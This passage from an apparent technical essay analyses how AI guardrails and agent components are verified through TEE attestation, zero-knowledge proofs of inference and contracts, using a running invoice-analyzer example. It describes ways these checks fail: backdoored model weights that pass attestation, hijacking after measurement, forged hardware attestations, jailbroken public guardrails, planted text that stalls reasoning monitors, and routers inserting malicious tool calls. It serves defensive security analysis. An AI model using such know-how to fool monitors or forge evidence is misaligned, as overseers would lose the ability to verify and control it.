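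Jin and colleagues report that the system increased latency by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% for the individual operations they timed. A Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, and a Loki check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. They attribute the delay to encryption and to the network connections that the TEE requires. Times varied widely between requests, so these percentages are approximate. Generating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.

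The machine cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. Over a month of continuous use, that is about $140 instead of $8. It cost more mainly because Nitro Enclaves must hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory, which requires a larger machine. The ratio would probably be much lower for a company whose analyzer already needs a large machine.

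### Zero-knowledge proof of execution

Attestation makes the TEE's manufacturer or operator part of the trusted computing base. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that a bug in a processor's built-in code, or an attack that exploits physical side effects of a computation, can defeat a TEE's protections.

A cryptographic proof of execution avoids this dependence. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model, a value that fixes its weights without listing them. For each request, it then proves that the output *y* satisfies

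*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*)

where *W* stands for the committed weights, *x* for the prompt and *s* for a seed that determines any random choices. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a *zero-knowledge* proof.

To build the proof, the provider expresses the computation as additions and multiplications modulo a prime number, with lookup tables for operations that don't fit this form. It then encodes the intermediate results as polynomials. The verifier checks relations between these polynomials at a few random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at relatively few points, so random checks are very likely to expose a false step. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for one such system, which is roughly the chance that the verifier accepts a false proof.

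An attacker who controls the server can refuse to answer, but cannot feasibly produce a valid proof for a label that the committed model did not output. This holds even if the attacker controls the hardware and interferes during the computation. The guarantee depends on the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and the link between the commitment and the approved model.

Such proofs used to be far too slow for routine use with language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to generate a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model.

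According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), another earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 graphics processor. Solberg's system, Sable, took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, also on one graphics processor, which would cost about 6.4 cents at public prices.

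| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one output token | The whole reply |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
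| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios are not directly comparable because each team used a different model and baseline. Both are far above the overhead of a TEE. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which computation with a TEE took 1.05 to 2.13 times the resources of computation without one.

These proofs also cover a modified version of the model rather than the original. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so the same input can give slightly different results. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If a company tests the original analyzer but proves the execution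 of the integer version, it reopens the deployment integrity gap, so it has to run its acceptance tests on the integer version.

The verification software can also contain errors. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a faster one written in C++ for daily use. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

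Providers can spend less time on proofs by proving only a random sample of responses. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues on a tiny classifier trained on income data, a full proof took about 0.6 seconds, while proving one response in a thousand averaged about 1.5 milliseconds per response. But at that rate, an attacker who falsifies a single label has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) instead samples within a computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values and reveals only some of them, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds.

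### The chain applied to the invoice analyzer

Suppose the company runs its invoice analyzer in a TEE at a cloud provider. The company records the expected measurement in the analyzer's binding and uses the payment rule as the verifier. For each invoice, the payment rule sends the analyzer the document and a new nonce, and receives a label with an attestation. It acts on the label only if the certificate chain, signature, measurement, nonce and hash are all correct. Otherwise it holds the invoice for a clerk.

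At the speeds Jin and colleagues measured, creating and checking the attestation would add about a tenth of a second per invoice, on top of the slower processing inside the TEE. This delay hardly matters for a payment. If the TEE and the payment rule are sound, the arrangement stops the following attacks.

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A download server delivers an altered analyzer. | The signature or the pinned hash fails at installation. |
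| An attacker redirects a version tag to malicious code. | The code does not match the pinned hash. |
| An administrator installs another build or lowers the threshold. | The measurement does not match the binding. |
| An intruder reinstalls an old version with a known flaw. | The company no longer accepts that version's measurement. |
| An imitation analyzer runs on an ordinary server. | It cannot produce a valid TEE signature. |
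| An attacker presents an old attestation. | The nonce is wrong. |
| An attacker changes the label or moves it to another invoice. | The hash of the nonce, invoice and label does not match. |
| The agent asks for payment without consulting the analyzer. | The payment rule has no valid attestation and holds the invoice. |

The defense against the last attack works only if the payment rule alone holds the bank credentials. If the agent has a copy, it can pay the forger directly, and attesting the analyzer won't prevent that. The payment rule needs similar protection, because anyone who can edit it can remove the checks.

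For unusually large invoices, the company could also require a zero-knowledge proof, so that a flaw in the TEE would not be enough to falsify the model's output. FlashProve's one-token default would suffice if the label is a single token and the invoice and the analyzer's instructions together fit within the length limit. The proof would cover only the language model, so the company would still need attestation, or a separate check, for the code that extracts the invoice's text and looks up the supplier.

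## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Suppose a dishonest supplier built a backdoor into the invoice analyzer before the company tested it. The analyzer passes the acceptance test, and the company measures the approved files and records the result in the binding, so the expected measurement is the hash of the backdoored version. When a forged invoice with the trigger arrives, the analyzer labels it "trusted". The certificate chain, signature, measurement, nonce and hash all pass the payment rule's checks, and the company pays the forger. The same will happen with every later invoice that contains the trigger.

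A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program will do with a particular invoice. Attestation even helps a supplier who planted a backdoor a little, because nobody can swap the backdoored version for a clean one without causing a mismatch. A zero-knowledge proof has the same limit, since the equation *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*) can hold for both backdoored and clean weights.

A hash is evidence about behavior only when someone has examined the program behind it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* makes this point about public logs of software releases, which prevent an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build but don't guarantee that anyone inspected the builds they list. A reviewer could read the code that unpacks invoices for the analyzer, but nobody can review a model's billions of weights that way. For some kinds of model, a backdoor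 can provably escape every efficient test.

Attested labels are still useful after a loss. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, designed signed records for AI agents that delegate work to agents at other companies. The software that hosts an agent signs a hash of everything the agent releases. The signature is valid even if an attacker has steered the agent, and Liu and Yu claim only that investigators can later establish who released the output. After it has paid the forger, the invoice company could similarly use its attestations to find out which version of the analyzer passed the forgery and which other invoices that version labeled "trusted".

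### Takeover after loading

An adversary can also take control of a sound analyzer after the TEE has measured it. *SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) explains that early forms of remote attestation covered only a hash of the code loaded into memory. Some attacks leave that code unchanged. In a *code-reuse attack*, the intruder makes a program run pieces of its own code in an order its programmers never intended. Other attacks change only data, such as the threshold above which the analyzer labels an invoice "untrusted".

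The TEE doesn't keep out a hostile invoice, because the analyzer has to open it inside the protected memory. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in the unpacking code can then request attestations as the analyzer does. The verifier trusted the signed data only because approved code computed it, and that reason no longer holds. The intruder can submit Hash(*n*, *x*, "trusted") for any invoice, using the current nonce, and the TEE will sign it with the original, correct measurement. A fresh nonce proves that the signature is new, but the measurement was taken when the program loaded, which may have been months earlier.

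Jin and colleagues describe a related weakness in their own system. The measurement does not cover the developer's private agent. If a flaw in the measured program lets that agent execute commands inside the TEE, the agent can bypass the guardrail while the attestation remains valid. They suggest letting developers add only prompts and other non-executable material. The invoice company could take a similar precaution by unpacking documents in a separate process that has no access to the attestation service. An attacker who took over that process with a malicious invoice would still have to escape it before signing anything.

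### Unmeasured models and false inputs

Jin and colleagues ran their content filter, Llama Guard 3, outside the TEE. The measured program sent text to an outside service, OpenRouter, and acted on the result. The measurement therefore covered the code that made the call but not the model's weights. If the service had replaced Llama Guard with a model that labels everything safe, the measurement would have stayed the same.

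The public code specifies which services the program calls and how, and the program can check a service's certificate to confirm that it is talking to the genuine one. The verifier must decide whether to trust that service. A certificate shows who operates the service, but the operator can still load any weights it likes.

The company could ask the model's host for an attestation as well, and have the analyzer check it before each call. The analyzer would then have to confirm that the machine it checked is the one it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. In a *diversion attack*, the client verifies a genuine TEE but sends its encrypted data to a different machine. None of the seven ways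 the researchers tested of tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw affects systems in use, including the one Meta built for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

With a signed hash of the nonce, invoice and label, a label from the wrong machine would fail the check unless that machine could produce a valid TEE signature for the approved measurement. But the invoice would already have reached the attacker.

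False information can also reach an analyzer that runs entirely inside the TEE and works correctly. Liu and Yu assume in their threat model that an adversary may control the responses an agent gets from its tools. The invoice analyzer similarly depends on the list of approved suppliers. If someone adds a forger to the list, the unaltered analyzer will label the forger's invoices "trusted" and still satisfy its contract, because the contract lets it assume that the list is current.

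The company could include the list in the signed hash:

*d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *ℓ*, *r*)

where *ℓ* is the hash of the supplier list. The payment rule could then detect that the analyzer had used an unofficial list. It could not detect that a clerk had been tricked into adding the forger to the official one. Loki, the fact checker in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, has a similar weakness because it gets its evidence from web searches. Someone who can place false pages where Loki will find them may be able to change its finding without touching Loki or the TEE.

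The document itself can cause the same problem. A PDF may contain a text layer that differs from the visible page. If the analyzer reads the text layer and the agent reads the page image, they can get different account numbers from the same file, even though the file's hash matches for both.

### Failure of the hardware root

The company's checks rely on the assumption that only a genuine TEE running the measured program can sign an attestation. Attacks published since 2025 show that this assumption can fail on widely used Intel and AMD processors.

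*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that expose a TEE's protected memory to someone with physical access to the machine. Intel's SGX and TDX designs keep the attestation key in that memory, so the attacker can take it and forge reports. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, can reach SGX attestation keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

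An attacker with such a key could run a fake analyzer on an unprotected computer and sign the approved measurement together with a fresh nonce. The payment rule would accept the fake analyzer's labels. Pinning would still protect the company's own installation, but the company would no longer know whether the labels it received came from that installation.

Neither manufacturer plans to fix this on current hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks fall outside what the technology protects against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position for AMD's design, SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key, but only after they learn of the theft. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025, after the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations with a genuine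 key. Verifiers had to download the new lists, and the sample verification tool supplied with the bot still accepted the fakes because it used an old copy.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Fabricked*, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes and the corresponding version values in attestation reports. A verifier has to require the new values, or it will keep accepting machines without the fixes.

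Checking firmware versions may not be enough for older hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. AMD designed these keys so that a machine with outdated firmware could not sign as if it had the latest version, but an attacker who has the secret can produce such a signature.

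In September 2026, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported another forgery of TDX attestations, this time by an attacker who controls a server's software and has brief physical access to the machine. The researchers do not think a simple software patch is feasible. Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models.

Physical attacks matter even to a company whose analyzer runs in a guarded data center. Ordinary attestation doesn't show who manages a machine, so an attacker can break into a processor at home and present it as one of the cloud provider's. Sakurai proposes that the provider sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. A key stolen from the attacker's own machine fails the comparison because the manufacturer's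 certificate ties the key to a different processor. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

This method excludes outsiders' machines with fairly little effort, but by design it doesn't protect against attackers with physical access to the provider's own machines. The provider's staff and hardware suppliers therefore remain in the trusted computing base. If a software attack extracts the key from a certified machine, the provider can revoke the certificate, but only after it learns of the extraction.

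The manufacturer is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that nothing in the attestation protocol would prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake trusted execution environment (TEE). A verifier has no technical way to rule this out.

### An accurate proof and an inaccurate filter

A filter can also let harmful content through even if no adversary has compromised the hardware, the supply chain or the running program. Jin and colleagues measured how accurate their two guardrails were, using one public dataset for each.

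| Guardrail and category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unsafe content | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 3, safe content | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Loki, false claims | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Loki, true claims | 0.61 | 0.74 |

A valid proof could show only that the approved program had sent the text to the outside service for checking. Even if the service used the real Llama Guard, the result could be wrong. Llama Guard recognized 54% of the unsafe content (its *recall* for that category) and missed 46%. Of the content it labeled safe, 87% was safe (its *precision* for that category), so about one in eight of the texts that passed should not have. Loki missed 19% of false claims and rejected 39% of true ones.

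Nobody had compromised either guardrail. The miss rates would probably differ on other data, and Jin and colleagues ran the experiments mainly to measure speed, not to find the most accurate guardrail. But a proof's validity doesn't depend on the guardrail's accuracy, so a filter that caught everything would have produced the same kind of proof.

If the measurement also covers the model's weights, a valid attestation shows an operator who has tested a filter that the tested version is the one in service. The operator can then decide whether the miss rate found in testing is acceptable or add further checks. An operator who sees only the attestation might assume a far lower rate. Frequent accidental misses also help an adversary, because one deliberate miss will not look suspicious if the filter routinely misses nearly half of the unsafe content.

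These error rates are one reason Jin and colleagues refuse to call their proof a proof of safety. Another is that the guardrail has to be public, so a malicious developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until one gets through. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice with a valid proof attached because its developer has *jailbroken* the guardrail, meaning got around it with specially chosen text. The guardrail itself is uncompromised and in its proper place. Jin and colleagues also list flaws in the measured program, such as one that would let the agent bypass the guardrail.

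They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails considered best practice on the basis of research, shared benchmarks and adversarial testing. Most users cannot evaluate a guardrail themselves, so they would rely on the judgment of the wider community. This advice is sensible, but the evidence of safety then comes from the testing, and the proof only links that evidence to the parts of the running system that the measurement covers.

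### Attestation while the program runs

One reply to these objections is to measure more than the loaded code. *Control-flow attestation* records the path a program takes through its instructions, including the branches it follows and the functions it calls. The device signs this record, and the verifier compares it with the paths the approved program can take. Abera and colleagues note that such methods can detect code-reuse attacks, and that some can even detect attacks that alter only a program's data.

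This addresses the hostile invoice that takes over the unpacking code. The hijacked analyzer would execute its instructions in an order that the approved program never uses, so the payment rule could reject its label. A verifier that checks only the execution path would have more trouble detecting an altered threshold, because the analyzer would then take the same branch to "trusted" that it takes for every genuine invoice.

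Recording and checking execution can take a lot of computation. SADAN, Abera and colleagues' scheme for networks of devices such as self-driving cars, reduces this work by having a randomly chosen group of devices examine a device thoroughly only after another device reports it. An invoice system using this approach would need a similar reason for suspicion, and a single false "trusted" result may not provide one. Run-time attestation is also only as secure as the hardware that signs the record. Abera and colleagues assume that this hardware is secure and exclude physical attacks, so a stolen attestation key would defeat control-flow attestation too.

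A simpler response is to repeat the measurement. If the company inspects the analyzer's memory every hour, an intruder can no longer stay there for months without risking detection. But one payment takes only a few seconds, so an intruder who knows the schedule can take over just after one inspection, label a forgery "trusted" and restore the original state before the next.

### How the order of measurement limits the adversary

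The intruder may also control the component that does the measuring. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) models an adversary who can corrupt and repair components at any time, including those that measure others. Because measurement can at best detect corruption and cannot prevent it, Rowe aims to make undetected corruption as hard as possible.

Rowe's example is an office network that admits a computer only after a fresh virus scan. The scan depends on both the virus checker and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because a corrupted kernel can hide an infected folder from an intact checker. Two other components measure the checker and the kernel, and a hardware root measures those two components when the computer starts.

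Suppose the computer already contains malware, and the network requests the virus scan before it requests a measurement of the checker. The adversary can corrupt the checker weeks in advance, have it report a clean scan, and restore it just before it is measured, so that all the evidence looks good. This plan fails if the checker is measured before the scan. The adversary must then either corrupt the checker or kernel in the short interval between the measurement and the scan, or already control something deeper in the system.

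Rowe proves this for any system that measures its components from the bottom up. For a component *t*, let *D*¹(*t*) contain the components that can measure *t*, along with those that give the measurers an accurate view of the system. Let *D*²(*t*) contain the components that play the same roles for the members of *D*¹(*t*). Suppose that something other than the hardware root measures *t*, that every member of *D*¹(*t*) was measured first, and that no measurement found a problem. If *t* is nevertheless corrupt, at least one of these statements must be true:

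- The adversary corrupted a member of *D*¹(*t*) after its own measurement.
- The adversary had earlier corrupted a member of *D*²(*t*).

Rowe calls this the "recent or deep" theorem. The proof begins with some member *m* of *D*¹(*t*) that must have been corrupt when it measured *t* or supported the measurement, because an honest measurer with an accurate view would have detected that *t* was corrupt. If *m* was clean at its own earlier measurement, the adversary has corrupted it since then, which is the recent case. If *m* was already corrupt, the measurement of *m* should have shown a problem but did not, so a component involved in that measurement was also corrupt. This component belongs to *D*²(*t*), which is the deep case.

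The company also needs evidence that the measurements happened in the right order. A trusted platform module stores measurements in registers as hash chains, so a register preserves the order of its entries. Rowe shows that sharing one register among all components is unsafe, because a corrupted virus checker can write the expected values in the expected order for measurements that nobody took. Rowe instead uses registers that only particular components can write to. Under further assumptions about the honest components, a report that uses these registers keeps the theorem's guarantee.

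For the invoice analyzer, the company could place a monitor outside the analyzer, measure the monitor, have it inspect the analyzer's memory and only then request a label. An intruder who took over the analyzer last week would have to defeat the monitor as well. A hostile invoice could still take over the analyzer undetected, because the analyzer opens it after the inspection and before returning the label. This is a recent corruption, and a time limit offers little protection against software that acts in milliseconds. A second inspection after each label would force the intruder to clean up quickly, and control-flow attestation could cover the time between inspections. Together, these measures would make a takeover considerably harder to hide.

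### Why these methods do not check the verdict

Rowe's theorem assumes that an uncorrupted measurer with an accurate view can always tell whether its target is corrupt. Rowe acknowledges that real measurements fall short. A code hash changes after harmless edits, and an inspection of only part of a program's memory can miss corruption in the rest. The theorem therefore describes the best that any measurement system could achieve. It also assumes that the hardware root is sound and that the adversary does not have the key that signs the reports. The recent attacks on Intel and AMD processors undermine both assumptions.

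If an analyzer was backdoored before it was approved, the accuracy assumption fails, because the measurer compares the analyzer with an approved state that already contains the backdoor. Measuring it more often, or from deeper in the system, would still show a match. To satisfy the assumption, the measurer would have to recognize a backdoor in the weights, which the acceptance test failed to do.

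Control-flow attestation doesn't solve this problem. A typical language model does the same kinds of multiplication and addition for a genuine invoice as for a forged one, and only the numbers differ. The program follows a permitted path whether a trigger flips the label or the model makes an ordinary error, so the record would not help the company tell a backdoor from a mistake.

Whether the "trusted" label is correct depends on who sent the invoice, whose account number it contains and what instructions for the agent are hidden in its text. Hashes and execution records can confirm that the approved analyzer processed the invoice. To check the label, someone has to examine the invoice again or compare it with other evidence, such as the account the company used last month to pay that supplier.

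## The damage a compromised component can do, and the breaches others can detect

A compromised component, such as a mail filter, could mislabel a forged invoice or rewrite the messages that suppliers receive. The rest of the system can easily detect some of these breaches, but a false label is among the hardest to detect.

### Five kinds of breach

| Breach | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
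| Letting harmful content through | The filter leaves an account number in a message to a stranger. | A search of outgoing mail for account numbers the company knows |
| Blocking good content | The analyzer never returns a label for a genuine invoice, or the filter holds back a reply. | A time limit, or a complaint from the supplier |
| Rewriting content | The filter changes the delivery address in an order. | A comparison with the original message |
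| Giving a false label | The analyzer labels a forged invoice "trusted". | Another examination of the invoice, or other records about the supplier |
| Misusing its own access | The filter sends copies of account numbers to an outside server. | Network controls and logs |

Blocking is usually the easiest to notice, because someone is waiting for the payment or the message, but it can still do a lot of damage. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack on analyzers that use a reasoning language model to judge each of an agent's actions. Text planted in a web page or file makes the model reason for dozens of times longer than usual, and the agent can't continue until the analyzer answers. If many agents share the analyzer, one such page or file can slow them all down. An adversary who controls the analyzer could cause the same delay without planted text. If unlabeled invoices pile up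 on the clerk's desk, the company might be tempted to pay them without a label, which would give a forger a way around the analyzer.

Some components in a similar position to the mail filter are known to have rewritten traffic and misused their access. Many coding agents reach language models through third-party routers, which forward requests to one or more providers. The router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read every prompt and response. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), an agent cannot tell from outside whether the router returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. These numbers show that some operators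 exploit this position, but they don't measure how often filters misbehave, because routers are not safety components.

### What fails when each part is compromised

The damage also depends on which other parts of the system rely on the compromised one. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) analyzes this for a system that keeps an AI agent away from both confidential data and the means to act. Its running example is an agent that reads an invoice and sends it to an approver.

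A gateway puts the invoice in a protected data store and gives the agent only a reference ID, such as INV_42, and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. When the agent proposes to email INV_42 to the approver, the gateway adds the caller and session and writes out the complete request *ρ* in a fixed form. It then computes

*h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(*ρ*))

where Canon(*ρ*) is the request in its fixed form and HMAC is a hash that requires the secret key *k*. A policy engine approves or refuses the request with this particular *h*. The executor, the only part that can send email, recomputes *h* and checks that the approval matches it, is recent and has not been used before. Only then does it fetch the real invoice and send it. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, *h* changes and the executor refuses.

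The gateway is a filter because it replaces content on its way to the agent, and the policy engine is an analyzer because the executor acts on its decision. The table lists what Ma and Schmid say fails in the basic design, which has one policy engine instead of an optional pair of evaluators.

| Compromised part | What fails |
|---|---|
| Agent | None of the design's guarantees. The agent can still misuse the summaries and any action that the policy allows. |
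| Gateway | Confidentiality, because the gateway can disclose the data it reads. It can also misstate requests, so that an approval no longer means what it seems to mean. |
| Data store | Confidentiality of the stored data. If the adversary can alter the records, a reference ID may also lead to the wrong document. |
| Policy engine | Control over actions, if the engine approves forbidden requests. The information it receives about requests is no longer confidential either. |
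| Executor | All control over actions. The data that the executor fetches to carry them out may also leak. |

Ma and Schmid tested the claim about the agent with 25 attacks, including altered or reused approvals and requests from the wrong session. The executor refused all of them and accepted four legitimate requests. The other rows follow from the design, because each of those parts holds data or makes decisions that nothing else checks.

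A compromised policy engine is in much the same position as a compromised invoice analyzer. If it approves a payment to a forger, the approval matches the request and is recent and unused, so it passes every check the executor makes. But the engine can't start the payment by itself, because something else, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice, has to make the agent propose it.

Ma and Schmid also measured what happens when the gateway overlooks some of the data it should protect. When it recognized every protected field, no protected value leaked in any of the 496 attack scenarios. When it missed 1% of the fields at random, values leaked in 18 scenarios (3.6%), and when it missed 20%, they leaked in 85 (17.1%). The gateway could treat up to 20% of harmless fields as confidential with almost no effect on the agent's work, so an operator can reduce accidental leaks by protecting more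 fields than necessary. This doesn't help against a compromised gateway, because the adversary chooses which fields the gateway misses.

### Contract terms that a program can check

Whether another component can detect a breach depends partly on how the contract is written. The invoice analyzer's contract guarantees one label for every document but sets no deadline. An analyzer that has stalled for a week might still return the label tomorrow, so nobody can say it has broken this clause. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) evaluates contracts against an agent's tool calls as they happen, and it likewise keeps a contract active as long as a later response could still fulfill it. If the company adds a thirty-second limit, the payment rule needs only a clock to detect the breach.

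The checking program must also be out of the component's reach. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a design for limiting what AI agents spend and verifying that they have finished their work. The design makes no assumptions about how the agent behaves. Its contract is a condition on the result, judged by a party that the agent cannot reach. Such a check covers only the run it observes, so a pass is not evidence about later runs.

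The mail filter's contract contains a clause that suits this approach. Apart from the account numbers it removes, the filter must leave the message as it was. Suppose the company keeps the original message *x*, with *n* characters, and the filter returns *y*, with *m* characters. The filter has only removed text if there are positions

*i*₁ < *i*₂ < … < *i*ₘ

such that the *j*-th character of *y* equals character *iⱼ* of *x* for every *j*. A program can test this in one pass. It reads the original from start to end and moves forward one character in the output each time the two match. If it reaches the end of the output, the filter has added nothing.

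This test is slightly too permissive, because it would still let a filter delete "not" from "do not pay", or delete letters so that the remaining ones form a new sentence. The company can prevent this by requiring the filter to report which spans it removed. The checking program then removes the same spans from the original and rejects the message if the result differs from the output or if any removed span doesn't have the format of an account number. The program might be a few dozen lines long, so a reviewer can examine all of it, as Anderson's third condition requires.

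A recipient who doesn't have the original can use a cryptographic version of this check. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022) gives the example of a government that must remove private information from a signed document before disclosing it. Any deletion invalidates an ordinary signature. A redactable signature lets anyone delete parts of the document and update the signature without the signing key, and the recipient can still verify that the remaining text comes from the signed original. But because anyone can make deletions, a valid signature doesn't show that the right parts were deleted.

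The company's checking program has a similar limit. It can verify that everything the filter removed was an account number, but not that the filter removed every account number. It could search the output for anything in the usual format and for numbers on a list the company keeps. But an account number can also be spelled out in words, shown in a scanned image or split across two sentences. To rule out all of these, the checking program would have to do the filter's job, and it would no longer be simple enough to review completely.

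A false "trusted" label breaks no structural rule. The contract allows two labels, and the analyzer correctly returns "trusted" for every genuine invoice that meets its conditions. The payment rule can check that it received exactly one label, on time and for the right document, but a false label passes all these checks. The limit on the miss rate can't reveal a false label on a single invoice either, because a contract that allows 1 miss in 100 is consistent with any particular miss.

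Systems with much more rigorous checking have the same limit. *Agenra* (2026) presents an authorization system for AI agents, with machine-checked proofs for the system's central functions. Its monitor verifies that a required approval exists, then uses it up so that the agent can't use it again. But the monitor doesn't check whether the reviewer was right to approve. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a valid proof before each of an agent's tool calls and shows that the recorded state then always complies with the contract. This compliance means safety only under further conditions on how the record relates to the world.

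### An altered payment destination

Checking is more complicated when a component is supposed to change the content. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, study requests that pass through several components on their way from an agent to the outside world. Each component has a contract

*C* = (*A*, *G*, *P*, *M*)

where *A* contains its assumptions about the input and *G* its guarantees about the output. *P* lists the fields it must leave unchanged. *M* covers the fields it may change, and states for each one what relation must hold between the old value and the new one.

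In one example, a policy gateway approves a payment of 5,000 to "alias:merchant:9". An adapter must then replace the alias with the merchant's bank account. A compromised adapter inserts the attacker's account instead and signs the result. The signature is genuine, but it shows only that the adapter made the change. A list of permitted operations doesn't prevent this, because the operation is still an ordinary payment. Even a permit for one exact payment doesn't help if the system issues it after the adapter has finished, because the permit will then name the attacker's account.

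Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, therefore requires a separate *witness* for the change. In this case, it is a record signed by a trusted directory that links the alias to a particular account. If *v* is the old value, *v′* the new one and *w* the witness, the verifier checks that

*v* = *w*.alias and *v′* = *w*.resolved

It also checks that the witness has not expired and applies to this task, component and contract. The adapter doesn't have the directory's signing key, so it can't produce a witness for the attacker's account.

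To test the system, Zheng and Yang listed 32 kinds of fault, such as a dropped source label, a substituted destination or a reused permit. They placed each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and generated 20 variants of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attack instances. The full system allowed no harmful effects in these attacks, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. On their machine, producing and verifying the evidence and issuing the permit took about 7 milliseconds, not counting delays from networks or durable storage.

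They ran the same attacks against six incomplete configurations. The strongest configuration combined a policy gateway with a permit for the exact final action, but didn't check how the adapter had changed the request in between. It allowed a harmful effect in 65.6% of instances.

Zheng and Yang designed both the system and the tests. The tests are deterministic and involve no language model, because the attacker is assumed to control the agent's proposals already. The 20 variants of each combination differ in details such as names and amounts but contain the same fault. The 65.6% therefore corresponds to 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, and a different list of faults would have produced a different percentage. Zheng and Yang say the results don't estimate the probability of a real attack. The comparison is still useful because it shows that two sensible controls can leave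 a gap that neither covers.

Continuity also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Someone who steals the adapter's key can sign the adapter's output, but can't start a new request, impersonate the gateway or create a directory witness. Stealing the key of an authority that grants the initial permissions is far more dangerous, because the thief can then authorize almost anything.

A false fact from a trusted source passes through the system unchanged. If the directory links "alias:merchant:9" to the attacker's account, the witness is valid and the payment goes to that account. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their system can preserve and enforce a wrong conclusion. If the system treated the invoice analyzer as a trusted source, a false "trusted" label would also reach the payment rule unaltered, with signed evidence of every step.

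### Tools that do more than they declare

Contracts can also control which tools an agent sees. The gate in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* reads each tool's contract, which lists the tool's preconditions, effects, risk level and required authorizations. The gate plans the most efficient route to the user's goal and shows the agent a high-risk tool only if it is the next step on that route and has the necessary authorization.

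An attacker who changes only the risk level usually gains nothing, because the gate evaluates only tools on the route. A more effective attack is to declare falsely that the dangerous tool can reach the goal in one step. The attacker can also leave the contract alone and make the tool do something extra when it runs. For example, a supplier lookup tool might also record that the user has confirmed a payment, which would make the gate reveal the payment tool.

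The ContractGuard defense has up to three levels of protection. The first level checks who signed each contract. If the signer is not trusted, it substitutes a trusted reference copy, or removes the tool if no such copy exists. The second level compares the contract's contents with the reference copy and restores any field that differs, even if the signature is valid. The third level also checks the tool's actual effects and discards any that the contract doesn't declare. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in a simulation with an agent that obeys every injected instruction it can.

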